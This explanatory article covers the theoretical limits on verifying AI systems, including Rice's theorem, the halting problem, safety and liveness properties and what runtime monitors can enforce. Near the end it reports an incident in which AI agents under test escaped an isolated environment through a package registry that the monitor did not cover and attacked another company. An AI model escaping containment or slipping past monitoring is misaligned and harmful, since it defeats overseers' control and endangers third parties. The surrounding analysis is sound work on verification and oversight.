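# Undecidability and complexity limits on verifying AI systems

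## What does it mean to verify an AI system?

Verifying an AI system means proving that it meets a stated requirement on every input it could receive. The practice comes from computer science, where researchers describe a program and its requirement mathematically and then determine whether the program satisfies it. This approach can also work for neural networks, which underlie most current AI, because a trained network performs a definite sequence of arithmetic steps, and one can prove things about arithmetic. This holds even though no programmer writes the network's rules and a training procedure instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples.

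Two bodies of theory limit what such proofs can achieve. Computability theory, which Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others founded in the 1930s, separates the questions that some algorithm can always answer from those that no algorithm can. Complexity theory, which took shape in the 1960s, studies how much time and memory the answerable questions require. Both apply to AI because an AI system is a program, and so is any automatic verifier.

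### Testing and proof

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), so a unit outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a toy driving controller receives two numbers, the distance d to the nearest obstacle (0 to 100 metres) and the speed v (0 to 30 metres per second). It has two ReLU units and computes

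f(d, v) = max(0, d − 2v) − max(0, 20 − d)

The car accelerates whenever f is above zero. The left unit computes the distance left after two seconds of travel, and the right unit computes how far the obstacle is inside a 20-metre zone. The car must never accelerate when an obstacle is 10 metres away or closer.

We can settle this with a few lines of algebra. If d is at most 10, the right-hand unit outputs at least 10. The left-hand unit outputs at most 10, because speed is never negative. So the left output minus the right output is at most zero. This argument covers infinitely many pairs of distance and speed.

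Now suppose training had produced an 18 instead of the 20. With the obstacle at 10 metres and the car at rest, the output is 10 − 8 = 2, and the car accelerates. The fault appears only when d − v exceeds 9, which requires an obstacle between 9 and 10 metres away and a car moving at under 1 metre per second. These cases make up one six-hundredth of the region that the requirement covers, so a hundred random tests in the region would all miss the fault about 85 per cent of the time. A proof covers every input, including those that tests miss.

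*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, makes a similar point with a single-threshold classifier. A threshold of 0.04 meets the requirement and a threshold of 0.06 violates it, but the two classifiers agree on every input outside that gap. Agarwal concludes that no amount of computing power helps a verifier that has made only finitely many queries. This is true if the verifier can only choose inputs and observe outputs, but one that can inspect the classifier can settle the question by reading its threshold, just as the algebra above used the controller's weights without running the controller.

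Verification of a network has a standard form. Write D for the set of inputs that the requirement covers and S for the set of acceptable outputs. The network f is correct when

for every x in D, f(x) lies in S.

For the controller, D contains all pairs (d, v) with d between 0 and 10 and v between 0 and 30, and S contains all numbers less than or equal to zero. A counterexample is an input in D whose output falls outside S, such as (10, 0) for the faulty version. The reachability problem is to decide whether the network has a counterexample.

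A proof also holds only for the object it describes, which may differ from the object that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, simple algebra proves that this function never falls as x rises. In the 32-bit arithmetic that mainstream machine-learning libraries use by default, rounding makes it fall from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

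### Writing the requirement down

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For many tasks, nobody can write one. Benedikt Bollig writes in his lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that stating when a picture shows a dog is so hard that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network to classify the picture. Other requirements can be written as formulas. Robustness means that small changes to an image do not change its label. Fairness, in one version, means that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender or ethnicity receive the same decision. Equivalence means that a small network chooses the same answers as the large one it replaces.

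The proof covers only what the formula specifies. With an obstacle 25 metres ahead and a speed of 10 metres per second, the correct version of the toy controller outputs 5 and accelerates. This doesn't violate the specification, which sets no requirements for obstacles more than 10 metres away.

### Sound, complete, terminating

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and returns a verdict. It is sound if it never declares an incorrect system correct, complete if it declares every correct system correct, and terminating if it always reaches a verdict in finite time. Any one of these properties is easy to achieve on its own. A verifier that terminates immediately can be sound by rejecting every system, or complete by accepting every system.

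For general programs, no verifier can be sound, complete and terminating at once. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which builds on Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt. The limit applies to every requirement on what programs compute that some programs meet and others do not.

Engineers usually give up completeness, so their checks can fail to certify a correct network. For example, a network that outputs max(0, d) − max(0, d) always outputs zero. To prove that its output never exceeds zero when d lies between 0 and 10, a quick check might bound each unit separately. Each unit lies between 0 and 10, so the check bounds their difference between −10 and 10 and cannot certify the network. These bounds are loose because they ignore that the two units are always equal. The check is still sound, since the true output always lies within the bounds.

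Actual tools also fall short of the definitions because of bugs and unsupported features. Manino and colleagues ran eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code for which they already knew the right answer. On average, the tools returned the correct verdict on 11 per cent of them and a wrong one on 3 per cent.

### Questions no algorithm settles

Proving that no program can do something requires a definition of "program", and the usual one is Turing's. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states, an unlimited tape of cells, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each state and symbol, a finite table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and what state comes next. Every other general model of computation that mathematicians have proposed has turned out to compute the same things. The table can be written as a string of symbols, so one machine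 can take another's table as input, as a verifier does with a program, and run it.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether a given number is prime is decidable.

A property is confirmable (textbooks say semi-decidable or recursively enumerable) if some procedure eventually outputs yes for everything that has it and never for anything that lacks it, though it may run forever on things that lack it. Halting is confirmable because we can run the program and wait for it to stop. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to a kettle, where waiting can show that it boils but never that it won't. Setting a deadline doesn't solve the problem, because no algorithm can compute a long enough one for every program. The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* cites a six-state Turing machine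 that halts after more than 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

If a property and its opposite are both confirmable, the property is decidable, because one can alternate between steps of the two procedures until one accepts. Halting is confirmable but undecidable, so never halting is not confirmable, meaning that no procedure accepts exactly the programs that run forever.

A reduction is a computable translation of one problem into another, which shows that the second problem is at least as hard as the first. Pérez-Acle's example is a program instructed to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", where opening the safe is forbidden. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a method that recognised every safe program would also recognise every unsolvable puzzle. One such program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds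 one. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled in more than 250 years.

A problem is undecidable when no single method can answer every question in an infinite family. Any one of those questions may still be answered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a machine that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. For over three centuries nobody knew whether it would halt, until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

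### What the decidable questions cost

Many questions about AI systems are decidable, and for those the issue is how much computation they take. Complexity theorists measure this as a function of the input's length n, and they normally count the worst case, which is the largest number of steps that any input of that length requires. Loyola Marymount University's course page *Complexity Theory* counts the steps of a small Turing machine that adds one to a binary number. On three-digit inputs, the machine takes between 5 steps (for 000) and 8 steps (for 111, where the carry runs through every digit), so its worst case at length three is 8.

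The main distinction is between polynomial growth in the number of steps, such as n² or n³, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. At n = 100, a machine that does a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a millisecond but need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. Even closely related problems may differ in this way. Euclid's algorithm needs at most about 2,000 divisions to determine whether two 400-digit numbers share a factor, but factoring a single number of that length may be beyond all present computers and methods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

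P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every yes-answer has a short proof that is quick to check, though it may take a long time to find. The standard example is whether some setting of a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true, where a setting that works is the proof. coNP is the class in which every no-answer has such a proof, and an example is whether a formula is true under every setting. "Every input in D gives an output in S" is naturally a coNP question, because a single input in D with an output outside S refutes it.

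| Class | Resource | At input length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | about a million steps, for an n³ algorithm |
| NP | a short proof of "yes" | quick to check a candidate; possibly 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to search |
| coNP | a short proof of "no" | one counterexample ends the matter; a "yes" may mean excluding 2¹⁰⁰ cases |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, any amount of time | 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ configurations |
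| NEXP | a proof of "yes" of exponential length | the proof alone may have 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, too many to write down |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory | the working memory may need 2¹⁰⁰ cells |

Everything in P is also in NP and coNP, everything in those two is in PSPACE, and so on down the table. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. Nearly everyone in the field expects that they differ, and calling an NP-complete problem "intractable" relies on that expectation. Theorists have proved, however, that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time, so a problem complete for NEXP or EXPSPACE has no polynomial-time algorithm.

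A worst-case result means that some inputs of each length are hard for any given algorithm. Those inputs may not include the ones people care about. For example, existing solvers quickly solve large classes of practical formula problems, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

### Three things people want to verify

The AI system being verified can be a network that computes one output, a model that runs in a loop, or an agent that acts in an environment.

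A network that computes one output, like the driving controller, performs a fixed number of operations and stops. Bollig shows how to turn a ReLU network and its specification into a single formula about real numbers. The formula has a clause for each unit, requiring that either the sum is at most zero and the output is zero, or the sum is positive and the output equals it. An algorithm can decide every such formula, so whether the network meets its specification is decidable. The obstacle is computation time, since the clauses for n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations and the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) even for simple networks.

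A looping model takes its own output back as input, as a chatbot does when it produces text piece by piece. Franco and Gershenson (2026) say in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that one pass through a transformer, the network design behind language models, is a bounded computation if its arithmetic has fixed precision. They add that a finite language model with access to an external memory can carry out any computation, so the theorems about general programs apply to it. Which description fits a product depends on its limits. Agarwal, who argues that nobody can certify alignment in general, accepts that Rice's theorem does not apply to language models with a fixed context window (the most text they can take in at once) and finite precision.

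An agent couples a model to tools. In Franco and Gershenson's account, the model reads its context, calls a program on a computer, adds the result to the context and repeats. A run is unsafe if the model ever calls a program from a dangerous class. They consider an agent that runs a harmless program p and, once p finishes, calls a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether p halts, which is undecidable in general. Bounding the context, the numerical values and the running time makes the question decidable but PSPACE-complete.

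Their definition of danger concerns the programs an agent runs, but often the worry is about what happens afterwards. The algebra shows that the toy controller never outputs "accelerate" within 10 metres of an obstacle. Whether the car ever hits something also depends on the brakes, the road surface and the other drivers over thousands of successive decisions, so proving that it never will requires a mathematical model of all three.

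## What does Rice's theorem prove, and what does it leave open?

Rice's theorem rules out a sound, complete and terminating verifier for general programs. It depends on the older and narrower result that no algorithm can decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

### Why no algorithm decides halting

Suppose someone has written a checker H that takes the code of any program M and any input x. H always finishes. It outputs "halts" if M would stop on x and "runs forever" if M would not. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* sets out a short version of the standard proof that H cannot exist. The proof uses H as a part of a new program G:

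G(y): run H(y, y). If H outputs "runs forever", stop. If H outputs "halts", loop forever.

Here y is the code of a program, and H(y, y) is the checker's prediction for that program when run on its own code.

When G runs on its own code, it first computes H(G, G), the checker's prediction for this same run. G then loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and stops if it is "runs forever". The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no checker can do what we supposed H does.

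For example, a checker H could run M on x for a million steps, then output "halts" if M has stopped by then and "runs forever" if it hasn't. When G runs on its own code, it calls H, which starts simulating that same run. The simulated G also begins by calling H, and that call takes more than a million steps, so the simulation runs out of time. H outputs "runs forever", and G promptly stops, so H is wrong. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because a slightly different G defeats the new checker.

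### From halting to everything else

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from halting to almost every question about what programs compute. In its usual modern form the theorem concerns partial functions. A program's partial function gives the program's output for each input on which it stops, and has no value for the inputs on which it runs forever. The theorem is:

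Let P be a property of partial functions. If some programs compute functions that have P and others don't, then no algorithm can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and correctly output whether the function that program computes has P.

The proof is a reduction from halting. Suppose that a checker C decides P. Consider the program LOOP, which runs forever on every input, and assume that its function lacks P. (If it has P, we can work with the opposite property, since a checker for one becomes a checker for the other when we swap its outputs.) Some program A has P, because the theorem requires that at least one does. To find out whether M stops on w, we write a new program T:

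T(x): run M on w and discard the result. Then run A on x and output whatever A outputs.

If M stops on w, T finishes its first step and then computes the same function as A, so T has P. If M runs forever on w, T never reaches its second step on any input, so it computes the same function as LOOP and lacks P. C's output on T therefore determines whether M stops on w. To get that output, we paste M, w and A into a template and give the text to C, without running T. So C would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

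For example, let P be the property of answering one particular dangerous request with "I can't help with that." A can be a program that always outputs this sentence. T runs M on w and then outputs the sentence, so T has P exactly when M stops on w.

The proof uses no details of P, so it applies equally to whether a program squares its input, matches an older version of itself or contains a bug. The newsletter Computer Things concludes that there can be no perfect optimisation tools, bug finders or backwards-compatibility checkers. "Perfect" here means sound, complete and terminating for all programs.

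Undecidability remains even when every program is guaranteed to stop. Rice's original theorem concerns the set of numbers that a program outputs over all its inputs, and he proved that it still holds if we consider only programs that stop on every input. It even holds for primitive recursive programs, in which each loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. For example, a program can take a number n, run M on w for n steps, and output 7 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, and anyone can find its output on a particular n by running it. But 7 appears among its outputs exactly when M stops on w, so no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever outputs 7. The difficulty comes from the infinite number of inputs. A fixed limit on running time makes such questions decidable, because a program can then read only a bounded part of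 its input, though the check may take far too long.

### The two conditions

The theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes. If two programs compute the same function, they must either both have the property or both lack it. An example in *The halting problem is overstated*, an online essay with discussion, contrasts "its source code contains an even number of for-loops" with "it outputs 7". Adding a loop that does nothing changes the first property but not the function, so the theorem does not cover that property, which can be decided by counting the loops. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint that applies Rice's theorem to advanced AI, likewise excludes the property of having at most 100 states.

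| Property of a program | Concerns only what the program computes or does? | Can one algorithm decide it for all programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Its code contains no network call | No | Yes, by reading the code |
| It has at most 100 states | No | Yes, by counting |
| It stops on input 0 within 1,000 steps | No | Yes, by running it for 1,000 steps |
| A particular line of its code never runs | No | No |
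| It outputs 7 on input 0 | Yes | No |
| It never sends data | Yes | No |
| It decides halting | Yes | Yes, because the answer is always no |

The difference between "contains no network call" and "never sends data" matters in practice. Suppose a programming language has only one command for sending data. A scan of the code can always determine whether the command appears, and a program without it never sends anything. But a program that contains the command may never reach it. A program that runs M on w and then sends a file, for instance, will send the file only if M stops. The scan is therefore a sound but incomplete check for "never sends data". It is no longer sound if the language lets a program assemble new commands as text and execute them while it runs.

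Strictly speaking, sending data is an action, not an output, so it isn't part of the function a program computes. Pérez-Acle proves the corresponding result for actions. If a rule judges programs only by their visible behaviour, permitting some and forbidding others, then no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

Properties that Rice's theorem does not cover can also be undecidable. The theorem does not cover whether a particular line of code ever runs, because two programs that compute the same function may differ in this. But if we place the line after a call that runs a program M on an input w, the line runs exactly when M halts on w, so a general method for deciding whether a line runs would solve the halting problem. Requirements on how a program produces its output can therefore be as hard to check as requirements on the output.

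The other condition is that some programs have the property and some lack it, which excludes only properties that are true of every program or of none. For example, every program computes the same function as some program with an even number of for-loops, because adding a loop that does nothing makes an odd count even without changing the function. A checker for this property is therefore correct if it always outputs "yes". No program decides the halting problem, so a checker for the property of deciding it can always output "no". Any requirement worth verifying is met by some programs and not by others, so it satisfies the condition.

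### All programs and one program

Rice proved that every checker fails on some program, but no single program makes every checker fail. For example, any given program either sends data at some point or never does, so either the checker that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is correct about it. A table of the right answers would likewise decide any finite list of programs, though we may not know how to fill it in.

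This is why it makes no sense to call a single program undecidable. Right after stating his result, Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

A program whose only instruction prints the word "hello" never sends data, and reading that line is enough to prove it. The Goldbach program described earlier, which opens the safe if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, is almost as short, and each part is easy to understand. But whether it is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, so nobody watching the program run would see it do anything wrong. It passed all of Pérez-Acle's test runs, which lasted between ten and a million steps. A problem list from an American Institute of Mathematics workshop on AI and number theory places the conjecture among problems that mathematicians generally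 consider out of reach of current methods.

The Goldbach program is hard to verify because the conjecture is hard, but Rice's theorem doesn't imply that the program will stay hard to verify. A proof of the conjecture would prove the program safe, and a counterexample would prove it unsafe. But a verifier that was sound, complete and terminating for all programs would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other conjecture that a search could refute.

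Mathematicians do settle some of these conjectures one at a time, as Wiles did with Fermat's last theorem. A more recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. A program can search for a counterexample to it too. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released it only as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the roughly 17-million-line proof the next day, and independent checking programs accepted it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar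 prize for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

This case also shows why proofs are useful where general verifiers are impossible. Checking a finished proof is decidable because a program can check each line, even though no general method exists for finding one.

Software engineers divide the work in the same way. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does. In both cases people spent years constructing a proof for one program, and software checked it.

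*The halting problem is overstated* suggests that such proofs tend to exist because programmers usually believe their programs work and have at least an informal argument for this belief. If the argument is right, a computer could in principle check a formal version of it. Programs like the Goldbach one are rare because programmers have no reason to write them. This explanation seems right for ordinary software, although formalizing the argument can take far longer than writing the program. It applies poorly to neural networks, because a training procedure sets their weights and there may be no programmer with an argument for why the result works.

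### Common misreadings

Rice's theorem allows the behavior of some programs to be determined from their code, though some readers think it rules this out. *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, an online post, argues that one AI cannot discover how another makes decisions by reading its source code, as some thought experiments assume, because no AI can do this reliably for an arbitrary program. One reply pointed to a program that consists only of "return 0", which halts. Another cited programming languages such as Coq, in which every program that passes the type checker (an automatic check on the kinds of data a program handles) is guaranteed to halt. This guarantee is possible because the checker also rejects some programs that would halt.

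The post is right about programs that an opponent has designed to resist analysis. But someone who wants others to be able to check an AI system can build it in a form that makes proofs possible, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent those proofs.

Another mistake is to confuse undecidable with unprovable. Some individual programs do have behaviour that a given set of axioms cannot settle. For example, a program could list everything provable in ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics, and stop if it finds a contradiction. Mathematicians expect it to run forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because doing so would prove ZFC's own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out unless ZFC is inconsistent. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built an actual Turing machine based on this idea, and Stefan O'Rear soon found one with only 1,919 states.

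If we add the axiom that ZFC is consistent, we can prove that O'Rear's machine runs forever, though the proof convinces only people who accept that axiom. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, which compares the machine to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines, therefore goes too far in concluding that mathematics can never determine what the machine does.

Any single proof system that never proves falsehoods must fail to prove, for some programs that run forever, that they do. Otherwise, we could decide whether any program halts by alternating between running it and searching for a proof that it runs forever.

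Testing also remains useful despite the theorem. A single run in which the program opens the safe is conclusive, though no number of runs can show that the safe will always stay closed. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases were mainly programs built to defeat a checker. On random programs, a short test usually gave the right answer. These programs ran on a simple abstract machine, so the result is weak evidence of how often real AI systems are hard to judge, especially when someone is trying to get a bad one past the check.

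The halting proof also applies to checkers that use advanced AI, because it makes no assumptions about how the checker works. If we patch H to give the right answer for G, we get a new checker, and we can build a new G that it fails on.

Pérez-Acle constructs a similar program for any sound safety verifier. The program searches for a certificate that would make the verifier declare the program itself safe, and it opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying the program would therefore be a mistake, so a sound verifier never does it. As a result, the program never opens the safe, and it is a safe program that the verifier cannot certify. It needs to be only slightly longer than the verifier's code. Anyone who trusts the verifier can follow this argument and add the program to a list of approved ones. But the verifier and the list together form a new verifier, and the same construction produces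 a safe program that the new verifier cannot certify.

Human experts face the same limit unless human thought can do something that no Turing machine can, which *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* considers extremely unlikely. *The Halting Problem*, a University of Toronto web page, objects that the contradiction arises only when the checker is written in the same language as the programs it checks, so a checker in another language might work. However, any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter, so G can still call the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts.

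## Which safety properties could be verified in principle?

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it meets a given nontrivial requirement on its behaviour. But running a program can still reveal violations of some requirements. If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", running it for long enough will show the safe opening. If it breaks the rule "eventually answer every request", watching it may never reveal this, because the missing answer could always come later.

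### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport described these two kinds of requirement, safety and liveness, in 1977. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). In their model, a run of a program is an infinite sequence of states, and a program that stops repeats its final state forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

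A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates the property, the violation occurs within some finite beginning of the run, and no continuation can undo it. The term is narrower than everyday "safety" in some ways and wider in others. It is wider in that it includes requirements such as serving requests in the order they arrive, even if serving them out of order endangers nobody.

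A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. For example, if a program must eventually answer a request, it can still do so after a million steps without answering.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, an agent might be required to only read files until it sends its report, and to eventually send the report. The ban on other actions before the report is a safety property, and the requirement to send the report is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety part contains the runs that never reach a point where satisfying P becomes impossible. The liveness part contains the runs that either belong to P or violate the safety part. A run in both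 parts must therefore belong to P.

Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. A safety proof usually relies on an invariant, a fact that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out the bad event. Suppose an agent starts with £100 and its purchasing code refuses any price above the remaining balance. The balance starts above zero and no purchase can make it negative, so the agent never overspends, however long it runs. A liveness proof relies on a quantity that falls as the agent runs but can't fall forever. If the agent has 50 invoices to process and each round ends with one fewer, it must eventually finish.

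Some requirements fall outside this scheme because checking them means comparing runs. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have published if the secret had been different, and no single run contains that information.

### "There is" and "for every"

Logicians sort such requirements with the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies a statement by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" in front of a check that always finishes. The lowest levels look like this, where R stands for the check:

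- Σ1: there is a t such that R(t).
- Π1: for every t, R(t).
- Π2: for every n there is a t such that R(n, t).

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) traces the letters Σ and Π to an older notation that wrote "there is" as a sum and "for every" as a product. The number after each letter counts the alternating blocks of these phrases.

The property "the program opens the safe at some step" is Σ1, because anyone can check a given step t by running the program that far. If the property holds, checking t = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually confirm it. The Σ1 properties are exactly those that can be confirmed by a search like this.

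"The program never opens the safe" is Π1, because the safe must still be closed at every step.

The property "the program eventually answers every request" is Π2 because it requires that for each request n there is a step t by which the program has answered it. An observer who has seen a thousand answers can't tell whether request 1,001 will be answered, or, while waiting for that answer, whether it is late or will never come.

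Confidentiality is Π2 as well, under Pérez-Acle's definition. A program receives a secret bit and publishes a sequence of values. An observer sees the values and their order, but not their timing, and can't tell whether a silent program has stopped or is still working. The program keeps the secret if it publishes the same complete sequence whether the bit is 0 or 1. This means that for every value published in either run, there is a step by which the other run publishes the same value at the same position.

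Rephrasing these requirements doesn't move them to a lower level. Pérez-Acle proved that eventual response and confidentiality are complete for Π2, meaning that every other Π2 question reduces to each of them. Both are harder to decide than "never" requirements. A device that correctly answered every halting question could decide for any program whether it ever opens the safe, but it couldn't decide either of the other two requirements for all programs.

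### Which side can a procedure confirm?

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 concerns programs with no limit on time or memory. For these programs, an algorithm can confirm every violation of "never open the safe", but not every case of compliance. For confidentiality and eventual response, no algorithm can confirm every violation or every case of compliance.

The proofs are again reductions from halting, and each uses a program whose behaviour depends on whether some machine M halts on an input w. The proof that compliance is not confirmable uses a program that complies exactly when M runs forever, and the proof that violations are not confirmable uses one that breaks the rule exactly when M runs forever. The program that solves a puzzle and then opens the safe already shows that compliance with a "never" rule is not confirmable.

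Confidentiality takes two constructions:

- One program runs M on w without publishing anything, then publishes the secret bit if M halts. It keeps the secret exactly when M never halts, so compliance is not confirmable.
- Another program immediately publishes 0 if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs M on w and publishes 0 only if M halts. It leaks the secret exactly when M never halts, because the two reports then differ forever. So violations are not confirmable either.

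Two programs built from a machine M show that no algorithm can recognize every program that eventually answers all its requests, or every program that fails to. The first responds to request n by running M for n steps. If M halts within those steps, the program loops forever, and otherwise it answers. It answers every request exactly when M never halts. If M halts after 500 steps, the program answers requests 0 to 499 and none after that, so a tester who tried the first 500 requests would find nothing wrong. The second program runs M until it halts before answering anything, so it fails to answer exactly when M never halts.

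The confidentiality result depends on what counts as a leak. In the second construction, the program leaks by staying silent. If we count a leak only when the two runs publish different values at the same position, violations become confirmable, since one can run both versions side by side until their reports differ. However, this definition allows a program to reveal the secret by stopping early.

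A sound procedure can still confirm that many programs never open the safe, but it will always miss infinitely many others that also never open it. If it missed only a finite number, one could add them to the procedure as a list, and it would then confirm every compliant program, which is impossible.

Kang and Kim prove a matching limit on searches for violations. Suppose a tester tries inputs until a deadline, which may depend on the program, and reports if it has found no violation. It will give that report for infinitely many unsafe programs, even if an excellent AI model chooses the inputs. A better model finds more violations before the deadline, but finding none still doesn't prove that the program is safe.

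### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 gives a general test for rules that depend only on a program's visible actions. A finite record lists, in order, some events that a program performs on a finite number of inputs, such as "on input 0, it publishes 5 and then opens the safe". The set of programs that obey a rule, or the set that break it, is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can generate a possibly endless list of finite records such that a program is in the set if and only if its behaviour begins with one of these records.

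If such a list exists, a procedure can confirm that a program satisfies the rule by running it, comparing what happens with each record on the list in turn, and accepting when one matches. The harder part of the theorem shows that only rules with such a list can be confirmed, because a rule without one fails in one of two ways.

A safety property can be impossible to verify for two reasons. The first is that a program with the property can lose it by taking further actions. A program that does nothing is safe, but one that does nothing for an hour and then opens a vault isn't. We can therefore build a program that does nothing else while it runs another program M, and opens the vault if M halts. This program is safe exactly when M never halts, which no general procedure can verify. The second reason is that no finite part of a program's behaviour is enough to establish the property. Answering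 every request is such a property, because a finite record covers only a finite number of requests.

The classical Rice–Shapiro theorem gives the same condition for properties of the function a program computes. Pérez-Acle extends it to actions that are not part of that function, such as opening a safe or publishing a value.

Rice's theorem shows that a rule is undecidable, but not whether compliance or violation is the side that can't be confirmed. To find out which, consider a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Every rule must either permit or forbid this program, and the side it falls on can't be confirmed, because a program that has been idle so far may be about to do something that puts it on the other side. Prohibitions permit the idle program, so compliance with them can't be confirmed. A duty to act forbids it, so violations of the duty can't be confirmed.

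Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require a visible act where they can. For example, "calls the audit program on input 0" is a confirmable requirement, because one run can establish it and nothing the program does later can revoke it. But a requirement to call the audit program on every input is not confirmable, because there are infinitely many inputs. And a program that has called the audit program may still open the safe afterwards, so a confirmable duty can't replace the prohibition that people cared about.

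### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

A monitor runs alongside a program, checks each action before it happens, and stops the program if the action is forbidden. For the program that solves a puzzle and then opens the safe, the monitor doesn't need to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. It blocks the instruction to open the safe if the program reaches it. Unlike a verifier, which has to reach a conclusion about every future step, the monitor only has to judge the next step of a run in progress.

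Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised what a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before it breaks a rule. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property. It can't enforce "eventually answer every request", because the program never reaches a point where it has broken the rule, and stopping it would prevent it from answering. A monitor that sees only one run also can't enforce a rule that requires comparing that run with the one a different secret would have produced.

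Pérez-Acle reports a related 2006 result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider. A check that must accept or reject each program before it runs can enforce exactly the decidable rules. A monitor can enforce only rules whose violations can be confirmed, but these include undecidable rules such as "never open the safe".

Monitors with greater powers, such as the ability to delay a program's actions, can enforce somewhat more properties. Suppose a program must issue an invoice for each payment, either before or after it. A monitor can hold back the payment until the invoice appears, so that no payment goes out without one. A payment alone would not have been a final violation, because the invoice could still have followed.

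A monitor can't enforce some safety properties. Basin and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. "Answer within five seconds" is a safety property, because once five seconds pass without an answer, nothing can repair the failure. But a monitor can't stop time from passing or force the program to produce an answer.

A monitor also works only if the program has no way around it. Kang and Kim illustrate this with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents got out through the package registry, a service for installing software and the only component with limited internet access. In Kang and Kim's analysis, the monitor did not cover that route. If engineers can list every way out of a system, they can check that the monitor covers each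 one. If they can't, the claim that every way out passes through the monitor is itself a Π1 claim that needs a proof. Even then, using a monitor often helps, since it can be far smaller than the program it watches.

### Requirements that nobody has formalised

These results all assume that the forbidden event has a precise definition. Opening the safe is a single instruction, which makes it a poor stand-in for harm, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. "Does not harm people" has no agreed formal definition, so it is neither decidable nor undecidable. Computability theory applies only once someone has specified which programs comply.

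Such a specification has to connect what a system outputs with what happens to people, which requires a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems with a world model that describes what would follow from each output, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both. A powerful AI system would then affect the world only through outputs that pass the check.

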